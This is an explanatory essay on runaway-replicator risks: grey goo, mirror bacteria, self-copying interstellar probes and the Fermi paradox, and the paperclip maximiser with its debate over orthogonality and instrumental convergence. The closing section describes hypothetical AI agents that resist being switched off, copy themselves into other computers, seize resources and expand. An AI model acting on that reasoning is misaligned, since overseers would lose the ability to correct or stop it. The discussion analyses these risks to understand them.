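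Freitas had calculated how fast the machines could convert living matter into more machines, but McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, pointed out that they could destroy it without converting it. They might turn a tenth of the matter they reached into copies and chop up the rest for later. McCluskey thought that destruction could then spread about ten times as fast as the waste-heat analysis suggests. Freitas did not calculate the relevant figure for the biosphere, which is the least energy needed to kill a kilogram of living matter, including the energy to build the machine that kills it.

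The critics have the stronger argument about defence. McCluskey gave AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as cases where spotting a threat early is not enough. Finney noticed that the defenders are assumed to have robots that can inspect every cell of every plant and animal, even though the goo is less efficient than grass. A world that had only recently learned to make the goo would probably not have those robots yet.

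So Freitas's heat limit rules out turning the whole biosphere into machines both quickly and unnoticed, but it doesn't show that people could stop an attack. Neither critic shows that anyone could build the machine they argue about, which would digest every kind of living matter, survive outdoors and copy itself in 100 seconds. Nobody has come close to making one. Freitas thought that such a machine was "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident" and would take a long, deliberate effort.

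### Would anyone need to build one?

Drexler's early proposals gave engineers a reason to make that effort. A machine that places one atom at a time is useful only in vast numbers, and the obvious way to make that many was to let the machines copy themselves. If industry had come to depend on tiny replicators, one might have escaped or changed.

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that industry would not need free-roaming self-replicators. They proposed a factory, perhaps small enough for a desk, in which molecular machinery fixed in place would join small parts into larger ones. The factory would have low closure by design, since it would depend on prepared chemicals and instructions from outside. It could make the parts for another factory, so output could still grow exponentially, but nothing inside could move about, feed on natural materials or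 evolve.

Drexler (2004) wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that the message of the work was that systems that don't copy themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture. This is plausible because a free-living replicator has to carry its own computer, power supply and equipment to digest whatever it finds. A manufacturer gains nothing from these parts and would have to pay for them in every copy.

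By this argument, there is no commercial motive to build a free-living replicator, which removes the most likely route to an accident. Someone could still build one on purpose. In the Institute of Physics press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Phoenix described runaway replication as the product of deliberate and difficult engineering. Phoenix and Drexler thought that an attacker with such advanced technology would find other weapons easier to make. That may well be true of an army that wants to win a war and survive it, but someone who wants to destroy everything might still choose a replicator.

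### What holds microbes back

Earth already has free-living replicators that feed on ordinary matter, including about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria. In more than three billion years, evolution has not produced a microbe that eats everything.

One reason, Freitas points out, is that even the fastest-growing bacteria can digest only certain foods and need the right temperature and acidity. Getting better at digesting one food usually makes an organism worse at digesting others, so a generalist tends to lose to specialists wherever it goes.

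Self-replicators also stop multiplying when they run out of ingredients. Much of the open ocean has plenty of light but very little iron, which limits the growth of plankton there. When researchers added iron to a patch of the equatorial Pacific in 1993, the plankton grew rapidly for a few days, until the iron was gone.

Viruses and single-celled predators also kill a large share of the ocean's bacteria every day. Any type that becomes common is more vulnerable, because the viruses that infect it can find new hosts more quickly.

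This record is good evidence against a biological grey goo arising by natural selection, but weaker evidence about a designed machine. Evolution modifies what already exists in small steps, each of which has to work, so it may never have reached some designs that an engineer could. Predators and viruses also rely on sharing their victims' chemistry. An amoeba has enzymes that break down bacteria, and a virus needs a host that can read its genes, so the amoeba could not digest a machine made of diamond and the virus could not replicate in it. The machine would still need energy and scarce elements, and would have to compete for them with organisms that are very good at getting them.

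Microbes once remade the planet. More than 2.4 billion years ago, the ancestors of today's cyanobacteria began using sunlight to split water, which released oxygen as waste. Water and sunlight were available almost everywhere, so these microbes could grow where their competitors could not. At first, iron in the sea and volcanic gases absorbed the oxygen, but around 2.4 billion years ago it began to build up in the air, which had previously contained almost none.

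Oxygen was poisonous to much of the life at the time. It may also have helped cause a severe ice age by destroying methane that kept the Earth warm, although geologists still debate this. Many microbes probably died out, but the fossil record is too poor to show how many. Others survived in mud and deep water, where their descendants still live, and some, including the ancestors of animals, evolved to use oxygen.

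Cyanobacteria transformed the biosphere with their waste oxygen, even though nutrients and competitors kept limiting their numbers. A replicator can therefore do great damage without escaping every natural check or turning the biosphere into copies of itself. But the oxygen took many millions of years to build up, which gave other life time to adapt. Life would have almost no time to adapt to goo that consumed the biosphere in 20 months. Humans also depend on that oxygen, so it is hard for them to call the cyanobacteria's effect bad.

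### Mirror life

The most serious current worry about a replicator escaping natural checks concerns mirror organisms. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed versions that mirror each other like a pair of gloves, and life mostly uses only one version of each. Its proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite versions throughout. None exists, and ordinary life could not evolve into one.

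Chemists at Purdue University raised the danger in 1992, after another team announced the first mirror-image protein, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026). The danger attracted wide attention only in December 2024, when the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) in the journal *Science*. The group, which included researchers who had worked towards mirror cells, wrote that they could not rule out a mirror bacterium that "acts as an invasive species across many ecosystems" and causes deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

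On its own, a mirror bacterium would grow at the same rate as its natural counterpart on nutrients that have no handedness, according to the group's technical report, quoted in IFLScience's *Synthetically made mirror bacteria could pose a huge risk to multicellular life*. The danger is in how it would interact with other life. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and mirror molecules have the wrong shapes. The viruses that kill bacteria would probably be unable to infect a mirror bacterium, and many predators might be unable to digest it.

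Unlike a virus, a bacterium also doesn't have to fit particular molecules on its host's cells, so one kind of mirror bacterium might infect people, other animals and plants. Certain inherited immune disorders show how dangerous such infections could be. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* explains that even a few gaps in the ability to recognise microbes can make normally harmless bacteria deadly.

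The most doubtful part of the argument is whether mirror bacteria could find enough food. Many of the scientists first assumed that the bacteria would starve outside a laboratory, since most of the sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* recounts that the scientists changed their minds while preparing the report, which found enough usable nutrients in the environment. The microbiologist Deepa Agashe told The Scientist, in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, that native bacteria would compete with mirror bacteria for the same nutrients. Of the three limits on ordinary microbes, mirror bacteria might therefore largely escape predators, but they might find less food than their natural relatives and face as much competition for it.

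Some researchers think the warning goes too far. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes a modelling study which concludes that mirror organisms would need large supplies of mirror-image nutrients, or a metabolism unlike any now known, to thrive in the wild. If so, they would be much less likely to spread than the 2024 group feared. The usual reply is that even a small chance of such a disaster is too large. Nobody can settle the matter by experiment without making the organism, so both sides have to rely on models and on what is known about mirror molecules and ordinary bacteria. That scientists "cannot rule out" a disaster is a reason not to build the organism, but it doesn't show that a disaster would be likely if someone did.

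Few scientists defend building mirror life. The synthetic biologist John Glass told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is a very bad idea (quoted in Ireland 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Scientists disagree about how close research should come to it, because mirror molecules could make useful medicines that the body breaks down slowly. Adamala says that ordinary biology could provide the same benefits, and wants a treaty against mirror cells. Ting Zhu, who works on mirror-image molecules, has called for more dialogue, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists weigh the risks of mirror life*. In September 2025 scientists met in Manchester, and then at the US National Academies, to discuss what limits to set. The proceedings of the second meeting, the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), distinguish work on mirror molecules from work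 on mirror cells that could sustain and copy themselves.

American policy on mirror organisms has reversed within a few years. In 2019 the National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two university projects that aimed to build mirror cells and "safely deploy" them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A presidential order in 2025 called for new rules on dangerous biological research. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July, prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Agencies have 180 days to issue guidance on applying it. The 2025 order's suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded research stays in force until that guidance and a new review system are in place. The policy does not ban privately funded work, and banning it would take further legislation or regulation.

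That gap matters because, if the warning is right, even a small initial population of mirror organisms could spread widely and irreversibly. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues at RAND, 2026) argues that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, since containment might become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make a mirror organism in ten to thirty years.

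## Self-copying probes and the silence of the sky

Grey goo and mirror bacteria could ruin the Earth, but neither could leave it unaided. To spread much further, a replicator would have to travel between stars. The best-known proposal for this is the self-copying or "von Neumann" probe. It would fly to another star, land on an asteroid or a small moon, mine it, build several copies of itself and launch them towards further stars.

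### Tipler's argument and the case for restraint

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that no other intelligent species exists in the galaxy, because its self-copying probes would have reached us and nobody has found one. A civilisation would have to build only the first probe, since the copies would build the rest from local materials. Tipler estimated that probes moving at up to a tenth of the speed of light would occupy the whole galaxy in about 200 million years, less than 5% of its age, according to *Cosmological thinking* (2010). *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) gives other estimates, from 4 million to 300 million years.

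The lack of any sign of aliens among so many stars is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues in 1950 where all the aliens were. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, considers Tipler's version the strongest, because it needs only one civilisation to build a self-copying probe. Even if 999 out of a thousand civilisations had decided against building one, the last could still have filled the galaxy with copies.

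Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build self-copying probes. They calculated that if the probes kept multiplying exponentially, the descendants of a single probe would convert the entire mass of the galaxy into copies within two million years. They also worried that copying errors could produce probes that turned a whole species and its technology into more probes. They expected civilisations to see these dangers and decide not to build the probes.

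The two-million-year figure is more useful as a warning than as a forecast, because it assumes that nothing slows the doubling. Much of the galaxy's mass is in stars, which a probe built to mine asteroids could not use. Builders could also program each probe to stop after a few copies, although selection would favour any probe that lost the instruction.

Forgan's main objection is that civilisations are not unified. Once the technology is good enough, a small group could build a probe illegally, so a ban would have to hold for every group in every civilisation. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) adds that fear might even be a reason to build probes. A government that wanted to stop anyone else from colonising other galaxies would have to get there first, and might send "police probes" everywhere even if it had no other use for the places they guarded. Some groups or governments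 might therefore build probes even though Sagan and Newman gave a good reason not to.

### Berserkers

In a darker version of the idea, some probes destroy other life, either by design or through a fault. These probes are called "berserkers", after Fred Saberhagen's novels about machines that outlast an ancient war and keep exterminating living things. The berserker explanation of the silent sky has five premises.

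1. At least one civilisation releases probes that destroy life or technology.
2. The probes spread through the galaxy before anyone can stop them.
3. They find and destroy other civilisations reliably.
4. They leave no sign that astronomers would have noticed.
5. They have not destroyed us.

The third and fifth are hard to reconcile. Earth's air has contained oxygen for more than two billion years. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes how NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory would look for oxygen as one of the signs of life on other planets. Probes that searched for life in this way would have had plenty of time to find Earth.

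Berserkers, self-copying probes that destroy other civilizations, might wait until they detect technology before attacking. Humans have been sending out radio signals for only about a century, so a distant probe might not have heard them yet. But Armstrong and Sandberg argue that berserkers could put a probe in every system with few resources, in which case one should be close enough to have noticed us. They count our survival as evidence against the hypothesis that berserkers explain the silence. It could still be true if the probes were sparse and slow to respond, but such probes would be less likely to keep a whole galaxy silent.

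Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, considers a looser version, in which selection on a cosmic scale removes species that advertise themselves, and cautious species hide. This version doesn't require one kind of killer to cover the galaxy, but it is harder to test because it predicts silence whether the galaxy is crowded or nearly empty.

### From one solar system to four billion galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg asked how much it would take to reach other galaxies as well. They included technology that doesn't exist yet, assuming that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task. Their plan has five parts.

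**Energy.** Machines dismantle Mercury and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels. They use a tenth of the power to launch material into space, and each new collector provides power to launch more. On the paper's figures, one square kilometre of collectors could launch enough material in five years to build nearly 700 more square kilometres. About six of these five-year rounds would complete the swarm, which fits the paper's result of 31 years.

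Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe's payload, the part that copies itself, weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They compare it to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into an oak tree. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, based on a probe that Freitas designed in 1980 using much more conservative technology.

**Launch.** Electromagnetic guns or lasers at home accelerate the probes, which therefore need no fuel for speeding up.

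**Braking.** Each probe carries a rocket to stop itself. The ratio of its launch mass to its final mass is e^(artanh(v)/w), where v is its speed and w is the effective exhaust speed, both as fractions of the speed of light. For a fission rocket, w is about 0.0397. To stop from half the speed of light, the exponent is 0.549/0.0397, or about 13.8, and the ratio is about a million. A 30-gram payload therefore needs a probe of about 31 tonnes.

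At these speeds a speck of dust can destroy a probe, so the plan is to send two probes to each galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at 99% of the speed of light.

The last two columns of the table show how long the swarm would have to devote its whole output to the launch.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Rocket | Mass of each probe with 30 g payload | Bright galaxies reached | Launch time, 30 g payload | Launch time, 500-tonne payload |
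|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

On arrival, each payload would build its own swarm and send probes to all the stars in its galaxy. Two or three generations of probes would be enough to reach almost every star.

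Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the most vulnerable. Both affect the results exponentially. If the fission rocket got half as much energy from its fuel, the probe would have to be about 300 times heavier. With ten times as much dangerous dust, reaching each of the most distant galaxies would take about 700 trillion of the fastest probes instead of 31. Even leaving our local group of galaxies would then become problematic, they say.

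The slower probes have more room for error, though. The heavier fission probes would still need only about a week of the swarm's output. If there were ten times as much dust, the paper's formula implies that each galaxy would need at most about a thousand fission probes, which would take less than two weeks of output.

The plan depends more heavily on the payload. A 30-gram machine would have to survive for possibly billions of years, land on an unfamiliar asteroid and build an entire industry there with complete closure, which no machine of any size has achieved. The 500-tonne version gives the designers more mass to work with but does not remove this requirement. The acorn is weaker evidence than it looks, because it grows in soil and air that other organisms made suitable over billions of years. But if someone solved this problem, distance and energy would probably not stop the probes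 from spreading.

### The affectable universe

Even a probe moving at the speed of light could not reach every galaxy. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years, measured by where the galaxies are now. The region within it, called the affectable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe, whose radius is 46.4 billion light years. Astronomers can see much further than any probe could travel because the oldest light set out when everything was much closer together.

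The number of galaxies a probe could reach depends heavily on its speed. A probe that maintained a tenth of the speed of light could go a tenth as far as light, and so reach only a thousandth of the volume, or about 20 million galaxies. It would have to keep accelerating to hold that speed, because the expansion of space slows anything that coasts. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, and when launched at half the speed of light they get about 4 billion light years from home. Ord's formula gives about 8 billion for a probe that maintains that speed. This is one reason Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts are lower than Ord's. Another is that they count only bright galaxies.

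Delay matters much less, because the roughly three galaxies that move out of reach each year are only one part in five billion of the total. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of them, and a billion years about 20%. Builders who wanted to be sure of a probe's purpose could therefore take their time, unless they feared that someone else would go first. But in about 150 billion years, nothing that leaves our local group of 55 galaxies will be able to reach any galaxy outside it.

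These limits are based on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on the model, and that the limits might not apply if the acceleration stopped.

### Would the probes keep their purpose?

How likely the probes' goals are to change depends partly on their route. Probes that hopped from star to star, five light years at a time, would need about 20,000 generations to cross the galaxy. The probes Armstrong and Sandberg describe need only two or three generations, which leaves much less opportunity for change. Armstrong and Sandberg use this point to argue against the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that colonists will evolve to care only about expanding.

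However, their count leaves out the copying within each solar system. Growing from 30 grams to half the mass of Mercury takes about 82 doublings. If every new machine copied its instructions from the one that built it, there would be many more chances for mistakes. A safer design would send every machine its instructions from a protected master copy.

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that manufacturing errors would cause a lineage of self-copying probes to die out long before it crossed the galaxy. These errors would build up even if the software stayed perfect, because a slightly inaccurate machine tool would make parts for the next one, which would then be slightly worse.

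In Kowald's simple model, each generation of probes works 95% as well as the one before, and a probe that has fallen to 10% of the original's performance can no longer copy itself. Since 0.95⁴⁵ is about 0.1, the lineage ends after 45 generations. With stars five light years apart, it never gets beyond 225 light years. The probes also slow down as they deteriorate, so the first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take another 114,000.

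Designers can make mistakes in a probe's instructions as rare as they like by storing more copies and taking a majority vote among them. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that accurate instructions would prevent errors from accumulating, and that the probes would keep spreading as long as they copied themselves faster than they failed.

Poor workmanship needs a separate remedy, but accurate instructions help with that too. A probe can check each new part against the specified size instead of its parent's worn parts, using the wavelength of a known kind of light as its ruler, and reject any part that fails. Kowald accepts that a probe could avoid the breakdown, as living cells do. The 5% loss is an assumption of the model, and even at that rate, a probe would still work 86% as well as the original after three generations.

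Kowald's stronger claim is that nobody would bother to build a more accurate probe. Checking parts takes time, and builders who lived a few thousand years at most would want quick results from nearby stars. That may be true of most builders, but one patient builder could fill the galaxy, as in Tipler's argument.

If some errors did get through, they might produce probes that eat other probes, since a finished machine is a convenient source of refined parts. Some astronomers have suggested that such predators keep the number of probes too low for us to notice. Forgan tested the idea on a simulated network of 500 stars, using the standard equations for predators and prey:

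- Prey increase by copying themselves, up to a limit at each star, and decrease when predators eat them.
- Predators increase by eating prey and die off without them.
- Both kinds travel between neighbouring stars.

The populations sometimes rose and fell in cycles and sometimes leveled off, but many prey survived. With Forgan's basic settings, the equations give about a thousand prey per star, a twentieth of what each star could support. Forgan called predation "weak at best" as an explanation for the empty sky.

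Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, found a flaw in the comparison with animals. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a mutant probe that preys on other probes could presumably still mine asteroids. When they added this ability to their model, the predators multiplied even when prey were scarce, drove the original probes to extinction and spread exponentially in their place. Chen and colleagues expect this to happen again whenever a new predator appears.

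They also consider a safety device that would stop a probe from gathering materials once it no longer recognised its relatives, but they advise against it. Linking the two functions might produce mutants that ate only their relatives, and the population would then stop growing exponentially. This advice is for people who want the probes to spread, and anyone who feared a runaway population might want the opposite.

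Both models use invented numbers, so neither can predict how many probes there would be. But Chen and colleagues' result undermines the hope that a lineage would stop spreading if it lost its purpose. The builders' probes could die out while their descendants filled the galaxy. Purposes could also change without copying errors. Ord points out that a civilisation's values might drift over billions of years until something very different had taken its place, which could be better or worse.

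### What the empty sky is evidence of

Nobody has seen a self-copying probe, which is puzzling if they are easy to make. Part of the explanation is that people have hardly looked. Kowald notes that NASA's Dawn spacecraft visited Vesta and Ceres, the two largest objects in the asteroid belt, and found no probe. But probes might also gather materials from the asteroids that share Jupiter's orbit or from the distant Oort Cloud of comets, according to *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025). A few small machines there could easily have escaped notice. There is much stronger evidence against probes that consume whole asteroid belts or surround stars with collectors.

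If people would notice such probes, the strength of the evidence from seeing none depends on how many civilisations have had the chance to build them. If the expected number that arose early enough and near enough to reach us is N, and each has a chance p of releasing probes that spread, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−Np). Seeing none is therefore evidence that Np is small, which could be because N is small, p is small, or both.

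Suppose N is equally likely to be 100 or 0.01, and p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.001. Silence practically rules out N = 100 with p = 0.5, because e^(−50) is about 2 × 10⁻²², and leaves the other three combinations about equally likely. The chance that p is high falls from 50% to 34%, and the chance that civilisations are rare rises from 50% to 69%. With these made-up numbers, silence is some evidence against easy replicators but is far from refuting them.

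*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) explains why N, the number of civilisations, could easily be tiny. Scientists usually estimate N by multiplying several factors, such as the share of planets where life begins and the share of those where intelligence evolves. They tend to use a single best guess for each factor, which hides how little anyone knows about some of them.

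In a toy example, nine unknown factors multiply together to give the chance that a star produces intelligent life, and each could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes low together.

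Sandberg and colleagues then combined published estimates of the real factors and got about a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The true uncertainty may be wider, because nobody knows how readily life begins. If finding ourselves alone would be unsurprising, we don't need to suppose that probes are impossible or that civilisations always destroy themselves to explain the silence.

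Armstrong and Sandberg's work makes the silence harder to explain because it increases the number of galaxies that probes could have come from. If probes can cross between galaxies, those launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than 2.5 million galaxies. Civilisations that launch such probes would have to be rare across all those galaxies, not just in ours. Based on published estimates, the chance that a region that size contains no other civilisations is between 10% and 30%, which is still not very low.

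A civilisation that expands at close to the speed of light can also go unseen until shortly before it arrives. Suppose one starts spreading in all directions at 90% of the speed of light from a billion light years away. Ignoring the expansion of space, we would see nothing for the first billion years, and it would arrive about 110 million years after its first light. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning would be only 10 million years. Observers in most of the places such a civilisation will ever reach would therefore see no sign of it until late in its expansion.

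*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses a model based on this effect to explain why humans seem to have appeared so early. If advanced life depends on n very unlikely steps, the chance of completing them grows as the nth power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Many small stars will burn for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear long after us. Hanson and colleagues suggest that we seem early because expanding civilisations will soon take all the empty space, leaving nowhere for later ones to arise.

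The model estimates n from the history of life on Earth. It uses our own date in the universe's history to estimate how often expanding civilisations appear, and the fact that we see none to estimate how fast they expand. It implies that these civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume and could meet our descendants in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes related models in which the nearest expanding civilisations are about a billion light years away.

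If this is right, replicators could be both possible and successful even though our sky looks empty. But the empty sky is not evidence for the model, because it is used to estimate how fast civilisations expand. The model also assumes that we live at a typical time for such civilisations to begin. The puzzle of why we arrived so early would largely disappear if there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stayed habitable for more than 50 billion years. Hanson and colleagues' estimates are best read as conditional on expanding civilisations being the explanation for our early arrival.

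Their model also limits how much a process from Earth could take, because each expanding civilisation runs into others and ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The top of that range is about one in 700 of the galaxies in Ord's affectable universe.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* offers another way to reconcile probes with the silence of the sky. Its machines can repair themselves, scavenge and use spare parts without needing to copy themselves completely, and they launch new probes only occasionally, from well-developed bases. Such an expansion might be hard to see from a distance. It would also leave most stars and planets untouched, so it would not fill the future in the sense this report asks about.

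None of this evidence shows how dangerous a probe launched from Earth would be. The sky may be silent because life, intelligence or technology rarely develops as far as it has here, in which case humans have already passed the difficult step. If the difficult step is building the probe, or surviving long enough to build one, it is still ahead.

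## Agents that pursue one fixed goal

Self-copying probes might fill the galaxy because their builders programmed them to spread, or because the copies that kept spreading outnumbered those that stopped. An agent that places no value on copying might also launch such probes because they would help it achieve another goal, which in the standard example is making paperclips.

### The paperclip maximiser

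The earliest known mention of the paperclip example is in a message that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list in March 2003. That summer, Bostrom presented a conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), that uses the example twice. It first gives paperclips as a "completely arbitrary" goal that a superintelligence might have and would fight to keep. It then describes well-meaning programmers who make a mistake in designing an AI's goals, and the AI turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom probably wrote the paper months before the conference, so it is unclear from the dates who had the idea first.

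Many people remember the story as one about a badly worded order. A factory owner asks for paperclips, and a literal-minded machine never stops making them. If that were the whole problem, more careful wording might solve it. The example is meant to cover any goal whose fulfilment would leave nothing that humans value, however the agent came to have it. (Whether a universe of paperclips really would be worthless is a separate question.)

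The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* records Yudkowsky's later explanation that he had in mind an AI whose builders intend one goal but whose internal workings develop another that looks arbitrary to humans. Researchers call this inner misalignment, as opposed to outer misalignment, where people specify the wrong goal. The new name makes the intended meaning clearer because nobody would ask an AI for squiggles. Bostrom's second passage is closer to outer misalignment, so the popular reading has some basis, although his programmers make their mistake when designing the AI, not when instructing a finished machine.

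A goal that sounds more worthwhile would not necessarily be safer. An AI whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could succeed by killing everyone who might get it, and one whose only goal was to produce smiles could cover the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* precisely defines an agent that values each paperclip in proportion to how long it lasts, adds up that value over the life of the universe, and always takes the action with the highest expected total. The trillionth paperclip is worth as much to the agent as the first, so no number of paperclips is enough for it. Some of the objections below depend on changing that feature.

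The argument that such an agent would be dangerous has three premises.

1. Intelligence doesn't determine final goals, so a highly intelligent agent could want something of no value to humans.
2. Most final goals make it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off.
3. A capable enough agent would act on those reasons, and people would be unable to stop it.

### Intelligence and final goals

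In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and final goals as independent, so an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a method for finding good plans can work for any goal. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

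A very clever agent might keep making paperclips even if it realised that they don't matter. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, the realisation would not change what the agent does. The thesis doesn't depend on Hume, because even if there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent might plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to understand them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, including scheduling his operations for Tuesdays.

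Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI could outstrip humans and escape their control relies on general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to question one's own goals. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching whatever goals one already has. The conclusion doesn't follow if the word changes meaning between premises, and if it means general intelligence throughout, a superintelligent agent could reflect on its goal and reject it.

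The best reply is to use the instrumental sense of "intelligence" throughout. Engineering, strategy and persuasion are all instrumental skills, and an agent far better than people at them could be dangerous without questioning its goals. It could also understand moral criticism of its goal without changing the goal. A paperclip maximiser might write an excellent essay on ethics if it expected the essay to lead to more paperclips. But Müller and Cannon are right that someone has to show these skills would be enough for an AI to take control, and calling the AI "superintelligent" doesn't show that. They accept that a badly designed AI with only instrumental intelligence could still do great damage.

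Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes the more radical objection that no mind could be intelligent without a rich set of values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves each turn and a game has about 60 turns, so there are about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games. Nobody could examine them all, and the real world has far more possibilities than chess. AI researchers call this the frame problem. According to Heylighen, animals avoid it because evolution gave them thousands of small preferences, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, so they notice what matters before they start reasoning.

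Large language models (the kind of AI behind today's chatbots) avoid the frame problem in a similar way, by learning from human writing which ideas are relevant. They pick up human values in the process. If asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, a language model would not suggest feeding people into it, because that would not be a plausible next step in the texts it learned from. An agent that valued only paperclips would lack this guide and could not tell which possibilities were relevant. Heylighen therefore calls scenarios in which AI exterminates humanity "astronomically implausible".

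Chess is a poor example for this argument, because programs built only to win play it far better than people. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned which moves deserved attention by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. As Heylighen says, it needed a sense of relevance, but it developed one by practicing for a single goal, and human welfare played no part in it. Heylighen could answer that a program can't replay the real world millions of times as it can a closed game, and this does make it harder to learn from practice alone.

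Heylighen's argument is stronger as a description of current language models, which learned most of what they know from people. He says that each step in a model's plan is there because it looks plausible in context, not because it serves one overriding goal. That is a good account of a system that only predicts text, but it is less accurate once developers also reward the system for completing tasks. The reward strengthens whatever steps led to success, including steps a human would not have thought of. Heylighen also makes an exception for AI agents selected for their ability to copy themselves, which he thinks could become dangerous.

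The orthogonality thesis, if true, implies only that an intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible. Bostrom also suggests that a simple goal like paperclips would be easier to build into an AI than human values. This seemed more obvious in 2012, when many people imagined programmers writing the goal by hand. Developers now train AI systems on vast amounts of human writing, and no one knows how to give such a system exactly one goal, even a simple one.

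### Why most goals would call for resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the classic case for the second premise in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being turned off, because it can't play while it is off. It would also break into other computers to copy itself, and take others' resources, because both would help it play more or better chess.

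Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can have good reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it. He lists five instrumental goals that would be useful for a wide range of final goals, and he gives exceptions to all of them.

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it might not |
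|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can keep working towards its goal | An exact copy could do the work instead |
| Keeping the same final goal | A future self with another goal would work for something else | Changing the goal would win other agents' trust |
| Becoming more intelligent | Better decisions | Good advice is available, or thinking costs too much |
| Better technology | More results from the same materials | Development costs more than the agent would gain |
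| More resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any goal | Rivals already hold them |

The sea squirt provides an example of the third exception. When young, it swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain.

An agent's pursuit of resources matters most to whether it would fill the future. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet might want the rest of the universe. It could use the extra matter to build computers that found better ways to run the planet, or to build more defences around it. Since self-copying probes would let it expand using very few resources, even a tiny benefit could justify expansion. This argument applies most clearly to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making power with no serious rival. He says an agent with rivals of similar strength would face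 strategic problems that nobody yet understands well.

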